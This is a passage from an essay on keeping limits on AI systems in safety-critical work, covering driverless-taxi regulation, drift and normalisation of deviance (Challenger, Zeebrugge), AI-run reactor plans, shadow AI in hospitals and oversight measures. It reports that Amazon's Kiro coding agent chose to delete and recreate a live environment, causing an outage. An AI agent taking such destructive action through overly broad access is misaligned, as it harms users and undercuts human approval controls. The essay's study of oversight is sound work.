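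The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that reviewed the events for Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days and recalled 950 cars. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

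Waymo used the same kind of permits and has kept expanding. In a new city, it usually starts with trained drivers behind the wheel, then carries employees without a driver, and then the public. By early 2023 its cars had driven a million miles with no human driver, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a typical police report. Waymo (2026) covers more than 220 million miles through March 2026 in five areas, including Atlanta. Compared with human drivers in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 94% fewer causing a serious or fatal injury.

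EVwire gives the same results as crashes avoided, which makes it possible to work out the counts behind the percentages:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Avoided | Waymo's actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | about 48 | 45 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | about 373 | 306 | about 67 |
| Any injury | about 862 | 707 | about 155 |

The 94% figure therefore depends on about three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, which is still impressive. The first million miles could not have shown this. At the human rate, there is only about a one-in-five chance of a serious crash in a million miles, and Waymo would have needed nearly 14 million miles without one to show that its cars did better. Regulators had to let Waymo expand before this evidence could exist, as RAND's supporters of early introduction would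 have predicted.

Waymo calculates its own crash rate, but it publishes its data and methods, while its competitors reveal less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates.

Waymo has also recalled its software several times. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move while being towed at an odd angle. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake so close together. Later recalls concerned cars that hit gates and chains or drove past stopped school buses. Waymo can correct every car with one update, but each update also changes the system, so the company's total mileage combines miles driven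 by different versions of the software.

### What an operator can copy

The three industries differ in almost everything except that somebody outside the company could say no:

| | Twin-engine airliners | New drugs | Driverless taxis in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to go faster | Airlines and aircraft makers | Drug companies and many patients | Waymo and Cruise |
| Main evidence | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a year's flying at each step | Three phases of trials, usually with a comparison group | Results of earlier testing, and crash reports |
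| Who decided | The FAA | The FDA, with ethics committees | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission |
| What forced a retreat | A defect, or a systemic problem the airline had not fixed | Results that crossed a threshold set in advance | Unsafe cars and misleading disclosure |
| How it turned out | No flight lost to a danger the rules covered, as of 2013 | Most drugs fail before approval | Waymo expanded; Cruise closed |

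An engine or a drug stays largely the same from one stage to the next, so evidence from the first stage still applies in the second. Engines do change, but the FAA knows which parts each approved version contains. The Air Transat accident happened after mechanics mixed parts from two versions. An operator using AI can keep the same control over versions of its own instructions, tools and documents, but it can keep a vendor's model unchanged only for as long as the vendor agrees. If it instead runs an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download, on its own computers, the model will never change without its permission. However, that model may be less reliable. The best closed models succeeded on every attempt at far more office tasks than the open-weight Kimi-K3 did.

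A product's safety record can be informative even if the product changes. Waymo's 220 million miles cover many versions of its software, but they are still useful evidence because one company writes every update, tests it for driving and sees the results from every car. A utility that uses a language model has none of these advantages. The vendor tests each new version for millions of purposes, and reading pump records is at best a tiny part of that testing.

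Aviation, medicine and road transport also count failures in units that everyone understands, though agreeing on those units took some argument. United and Continental complained that the FAA's proposed definition of an engine shutdown would count events in which the crew had not switched the engine off. An operator can settle on a unit if the job is narrow enough, such as renewing a prescription, provided that doctors record which mistakes were dangerous. Answers from a maintenance assistant are a poor unit because they differ too much in risk, with some concerning a missing part number and others a pressurised pipe.

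The FAA's method of estimating a rare failure from the rate of a common one is harder to apply to AI. The FAA could multiply the failure rates of two engines because the engines failed mostly independently, and it required airlines to work to keep them independent. An operator cannot safely multiply its model's error rate by its reviewer's miss rate, because reviewers tend to miss the model's most plausible mistakes.

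A comparison group is easier to arrange than most operators probably assume. A maintenance department could randomly choose which planners use the AI tool each week, as Penda did with its clinicians, and have engineers grade the plans without knowing which ones involved the tool. This would show whether the tool helps as well as whether it makes mistakes. The method can measure plan quality and common mistakes, but no single plant would see enough serious accidents to compare them.

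For rarer failures, an operator would need something like the FAA's world fleet, which counts engine-hours from every airline. The nuclear industry could come close to this. Its plants first used AI for paperwork, many use the same assistant, and the bodies that chose it already collect equipment fault reports from every plant. Those bodies could also collect the assistant's errors, sorted by version. Hospitals and water companies seldom have such a body, and they may not want to tell competitors or regulators how often their AI goes wrong.

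Finally, a regulator can withdraw permission, which an operator can imitate only in part. The operator can give an engineer outside the project the power to suspend the AI, and write down in advance what would trigger a suspension. But that engineer still works for the company, as Cruise's safety staff did. An operator also can't stop other companies from using the AI. Within days of Rolls-Royce finding the blade vibration, the FAA restricted every American 787 with those engines. A water company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model can switch off its own copy and warn the vendor, but other companies will keep using the model until somebody tells them about the flaw.

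## How deployment pressure weakens limits

An operator can set sound limits on an AI system and lose most of them within a few years without anyone deciding to remove them. Managers ask for faster work, the engineers who set the limits change jobs, and each small exception looks harmless because nothing goes wrong. Accident researchers described this process long before plants used language models.

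### Drift toward the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known account of how pressure weakens limits. It describes work as happening in a space with three boundaries. A company that crosses the economic boundary goes out of business, staff who cross the workload boundary have more to do than they will accept, and accidents happen beyond the boundary of safe performance.

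People have a lot of freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Managers reward the cheaper variations and staff prefer the easier ones, so over time work moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the boundary of safe performance.

Staff notice cost and workload every day, but they often cannot see how close they are to an accident. Defence in depth makes the danger harder to see. If a plant has three barriers and somebody disables one, nothing happens. Whether the next shortcut is safe then depends on the shortcuts other people have already taken. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

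One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Extra equipment had made the ship heavier, and it sometimes carried too much cargo and too many passengers. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais and the crew had to dock differently. Managers also wanted the ship to leave quickly. Separate departments made these decisions to save time or money, and nobody saw how the decisions combined. He argued that preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only delay the accident until something else set it off.

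*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the idea into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates. Rasmussen drew on inquiries into accidents, which leave out companies that drifted and then corrected themselves.

### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas damaged the rings on several flights. Engineers studied the damage and made repairs. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

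On 27 January 1986, the evening before *Challenger*'s scheduled launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the weather. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* gives the overnight forecast as 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how this firm limit became a vaguer remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". NASA launched the next morning. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

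After ten years of research, the sociologist Vaughan (1996) concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that people at NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, they explained away unwelcome test results, and knowledge stayed within separate groups. She rejected the usual explanation that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overruled the engineers. If she is right, hiring honest managers is not enough to protect an operator, because the people at NASA believed they were following the rules.

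### Why survival is weak evidence

The error is to treat a safe return as proof of a safety margin. Suppose a seal fails when the damage exceeds some unknown depth *m*. A flight that survives damage of depth *d* shows only that

*m* > *d*

It doesn't show how much greater *m* is, and *m* may be smaller on a colder day. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential inquiry (the Rogers Commission), made a similar point. On one flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring, and some at NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

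A run of safe flights is only weak evidence that the risk is low. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th launch, after 24 safe flights. Suppose someone had initially thought that a loss rate of 1 in 1,000 flights and a rate of 1 in 25 were equally likely. The chance of 24 safe flights is 98% at the lower rate and 38% at the higher one. After those flights, that person should still have thought there was a 28% chance that the higher rate was correct.

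Before the Challenger launch, NASA had better evidence about the O-ring risk than the safe return of earlier flights. The Rogers Commission found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The night before the launch, engineers and managers looked only at the flights with damage, which made the link between cold and damage hard to see.

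### How an AI tool's limits wear away

The limits on the factory's repair adviser could weaken in the same way. The adviser is nearly always right, so the engineer who reviews its answers starts to check only those that look odd. Managers notice that the engineer has spare time and assign other work. Mechanics complain about waiting, so the factory lets them start some jobs before the review. Then somebody asks why such a reliable tool cannot help with pressurised pipes, which the original plan excluded. The figures here are invented, but they start from the earlier estimate of one death in 1,250 years.

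| Year | What changes | Dangerous answers that reach a mechanic | Expected deaths a year | Chance of a year without a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the engineer checks every answer | 2% | 0.0008 | 99.9% |
| 2 | The engineer checks only odd-looking answers | 8% | 0.0032 | 99.7% |
| 3 | The engineer takes on other work and skims | 25% | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 4 | Mechanics start half the jobs before the review | 62.5% | 0.025 | 97.5% |
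| 5 | The adviser covers pressurised pipes, which doubles the chance that a bad answer kills | 62.5% | 0.05 | 95.1% |

By the fifth year, the expected rate is one death every 20 years, and each mechanic's added risk has reached HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000. Yet the factory has a 91% chance of completing all five years without a death. A manager could then point to that record and propose a sixth change, while the risk assessment would still be based on the engineer missing 1 dangerous answer in 50.

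Planted errors would reveal the problem much sooner. If the factory planted 40 a year, the engineer would miss about one in the first year, three in the second and ten in the third.

### Pressure from boards and investors

Robert Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells security software for industrial control systems. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he writes that plants have used machine learning for years in supporting roles such as weather forecasting, while people kept control of critical decisions. Early adopters are now putting AI into the control loop. Lee reports serious discussion and some early use of decision-making agents at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

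Lee writes that chief executives, boards and investors are pushing for AI, and that operators would not adopt these products so fast if they were not called AI. This pressure leaves less time for testing, leads companies to trust new vendors, and separates the teams that manage adoption from the teams that manage risk. He advises companies to test AI as rigorously as they have always tested control systems, and to keep the ability to operate without it in case a vendor fails.

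Lee sees many industrial companies, but he gives no figures, and Dragos sells the monitoring he recommends. But his account fits Rasmussen's model closely, and it also fits the Department of War's policy of measuring how fast projects deploy AI while a board waives requirements. Rasmussen observed in 1997 that technology was changing much faster than management, and that law was changing even more slowly than management.

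Lee also warns that AI makes it harder to find out why something went wrong. Drift can then continue, because a company that cannot trace a near miss to a weakened limit has no reason to restore the limit.

### Plans for AI-run reactors

In December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna. 404 Media reports that one of his slides projected less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations" at future plants. It is unclear what the 5% is a share of. If it is time, a person would intervene for less than 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift, which would leave operators little practice for when the automation fails.

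Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the claims "quite concerning" and said they showed an effort to move away from human control. Sofia Guerra, who attended the talk, feared that small AI mistakes could cascade into a serious accident or that people would lose the knowledge they need to act.

The department's Idaho National Laboratory is planning a demonstration called Prometheus. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, told a House committee in January 2026 that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate the reactor "with minimal human intervention", according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Six weeks later, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) described the project as using "human-in-the-loop workflows". World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) repeated the phrase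 in July, when the department selected the project for $60 million over three years. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a person can be "in the loop" and rarely intervene, but neither specifies which decisions the person must make.

The laboratory aims to at least halve both the time needed to deploy reactors and the cost of operating them. It has made the pressure towards cheaper work that Rasmussen described into an explicit objective, although no one has yet tested whether the reactor can run safely with fewer people.

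The published tests so far have been modest. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes a test in which computers in Idaho adjusted the power of a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana by moving an auxiliary control rod. The researchers used a model trained by reinforcement learning, not a general-purpose one. Chris Ritter of the Idaho laboratory said that the reactor's own safety controls always took precedence "in this experiment". That arrangement bounds the risk, as a Simplex controller would. It is unclear whether the same controls will still take precedence in later projects, once a plant has to meet a cost target.

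Supporters have a serious argument for loosening some limits. Wagner (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*, told senators that decades of overly conservative assumptions in nuclear regulation had imposed high costs without matching safety benefits. ALARP allows for that argument, but loosening a limit deliberately is different from letting it drift. JPL, for example, deliberately raised its rover's tilt limit after thousands of simulations, and the FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly further as their engines became more reliable. Deadlines make it harder to take such care. Wagner also cited a presidential goal of having three new test reactors sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, a date chosen for its symbolism.

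### The Amazon outages

Amazon's shop and cloud services are not safety-critical, but its experience is useful because both the company and the press have described what happened to its controls. In December 2025, an outage of about 13 hours in part of mainland China hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. Employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had responded to a problem by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo. Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer working with it had unusually broad permissions. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervening and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack.

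Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and says the same could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times also described a second incident, which Amazon says did not involve its cloud business.

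Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. A reviewer who approves dozens of requests a day could also start checking them less carefully.

In early March 2026, faults on Amazon's retail website left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for about six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. It listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. CNBC reported that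 Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and it did not introduce new approval rules for engineers using AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have, and that it has updated its guidance. It notes that the Financial Times corrected some of its first report.

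Outsiders cannot determine how much the AI was to blame, but Amazon's own account is enough to worry an operator. In December, an engineer had more access than anyone intended, so a required approval step did not stop the change. In March, a person acted on confident advice drawn from an old document, which could easily happen with the factory's adviser. Roytburg reports that Amazon was also cutting staff and urging engineers to use AI, though nobody has shown that either caused the outages.

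### When caution drifts

Tight limits can also fail gradually. If an organisation bans AI or takes years to approve it, some staff will use it anyway, without a harness, a log or a fixed version of the model.

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 518 American healthcare workers, about half of them administrators, in which 17% said they had used an AI tool their organisation had not authorised. About half of those users gave faster work as a reason, and a third said that approved tools were missing or could not do what they needed. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* adds that one in ten respondents had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical AI and benefits if hospitals buy approved tools, but respondents may also under-report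 breaking a rule.

In Britain, 28% of 2,108 family doctors said they used AI in their clinical work. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 11% of all those surveyed used only tools they had obtained themselves, and another 4% combined these with tools from their practice. So more than half of the doctors who used AI used tools their practice had not supplied. This is not always against the rules, since Eastern Eye reports that some regional health boards support AI while others ban it. Doctors in Sweden also use chatbots unofficially. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) explains that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have not passed the assessment that EU law requires for clinical use.

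Power and water companies do not seem to have published comparable figures, but their engineers have the same phones and much the same reasons to use them.

A ban can increase harm if enough use continues in secret. For example, if an unofficial use is ten times as likely to cause harm as the same use of an approved tool with checks, a ban reduces harm only if fewer than one in ten uses continue. However, the surveys do not establish that bans cause unofficial use, and staff who want to work faster might also bypass an approved tool if its checks are slow. *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (Rader and Brownstein, 2026) recommends that hospitals evaluate tools faster and involve the people affected, which seems sensible but is so far only a recommendation.

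Safeguards can also weaken when nobody revisits them. The FAA's 60-minute limit for twin-engine aircraft outlasted the piston engines it was written for. Rasmussen noted that people almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. If a factory requires a signature for every corrected part number, its staff will learn to sign without reading, and may do the same for an AI answer about a pressurised pipe. Rasmussen thought it could be safer to work close to a known boundary than to demand an excessive margin, because people under pressure erode such margins in unpredictable ways.

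### Keeping limits in place

Accident inquiries support several ways to resist drift, although none of the inquiries concerned general-purpose AI. They provide stronger evidence that a missing safeguard contributed to an accident than that adding the safeguard would prevent another.

An operator can write its limits and stop conditions before use begins. When Thiokol's engineers proposed the 53°F limit for *Challenger*, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. If NASA had adopted the limit a year earlier, the people who wanted to launch would have had to argue for an exception. Rasmussen favoured making boundaries explicit and visible to the people doing the work, and letting them practise near those boundaries. He had less faith in safety campaigns, which work only while they last. The factory could post the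 adviser's permitted jobs beside its latest score on planted errors, and, as with an error budget, everybody would have agreed beforehand what a bad score meant.

**Expiring waivers.** A waiver is permission to break a rule, and it should end on a fixed date unless somebody justifies it again. The inquiry into the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 found that more than a third of NASA's waivers for critical parts had gone ten years without review. Expiry alone does not solve the problem. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of the fault, but Mulloy then waived that restriction flight after flight, including for *Challenger*'s last. Renewal has to require new evidence, and preferably approval by a different person.

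Major inquiries have repeatedly recommended an independent safety authority. The Rogers Commission called for a safety office that reported directly to NASA's head, and NASA created one. Seventeen years later, the *Columbia* board found that NASA's safety staff still lacked independence, and recommended a separate technical authority with its own budget and sole power to grant waivers. Britain set up an independent regulator for military aviation after the official review of the Nimrod crash found that people had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. These cases support independence, but NASA's first reform also shows that a safety office can weaken over time. Rasmussen was more doubtful about separate safety departments, which he expected to become obsolete as regulators replaced detailed rules with general goals and safety became part of every manager's decisions.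 But a manager with a deadline is under the most pressure, and Cruise's collapse suggests that an internal safety team can do little when it does not control what the company discloses.

Staff should be able to report a near miss without punishment, and the reports should reach other operators. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly survived the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. It is hard to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, but the case for it is strong. A hospital could extend the same protection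 to a doctor who admits that an unauthorised chatbot suggested a wrong dose, because the hospital might otherwise never hear about the mistake.

When an AI tool gets a new task, site or permission, somebody should approve it as if it were new. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* accident is partial evidence for this, since one of the decisions that led to it was moving the ship to a berth it was not designed for. The practice has worked well at the FAA, which gives a separate approval for each longer flying limit. For AI, it remains mostly a recommendation, and the hard part is deciding what counts as a new role. A factory would notice if its AI adviser began to control a valve, but it could easily overlook mechanics no longer waiting for the engineer's review, because the software would be the same. Approval should therefore also lapse whenever people change how they check the tool.
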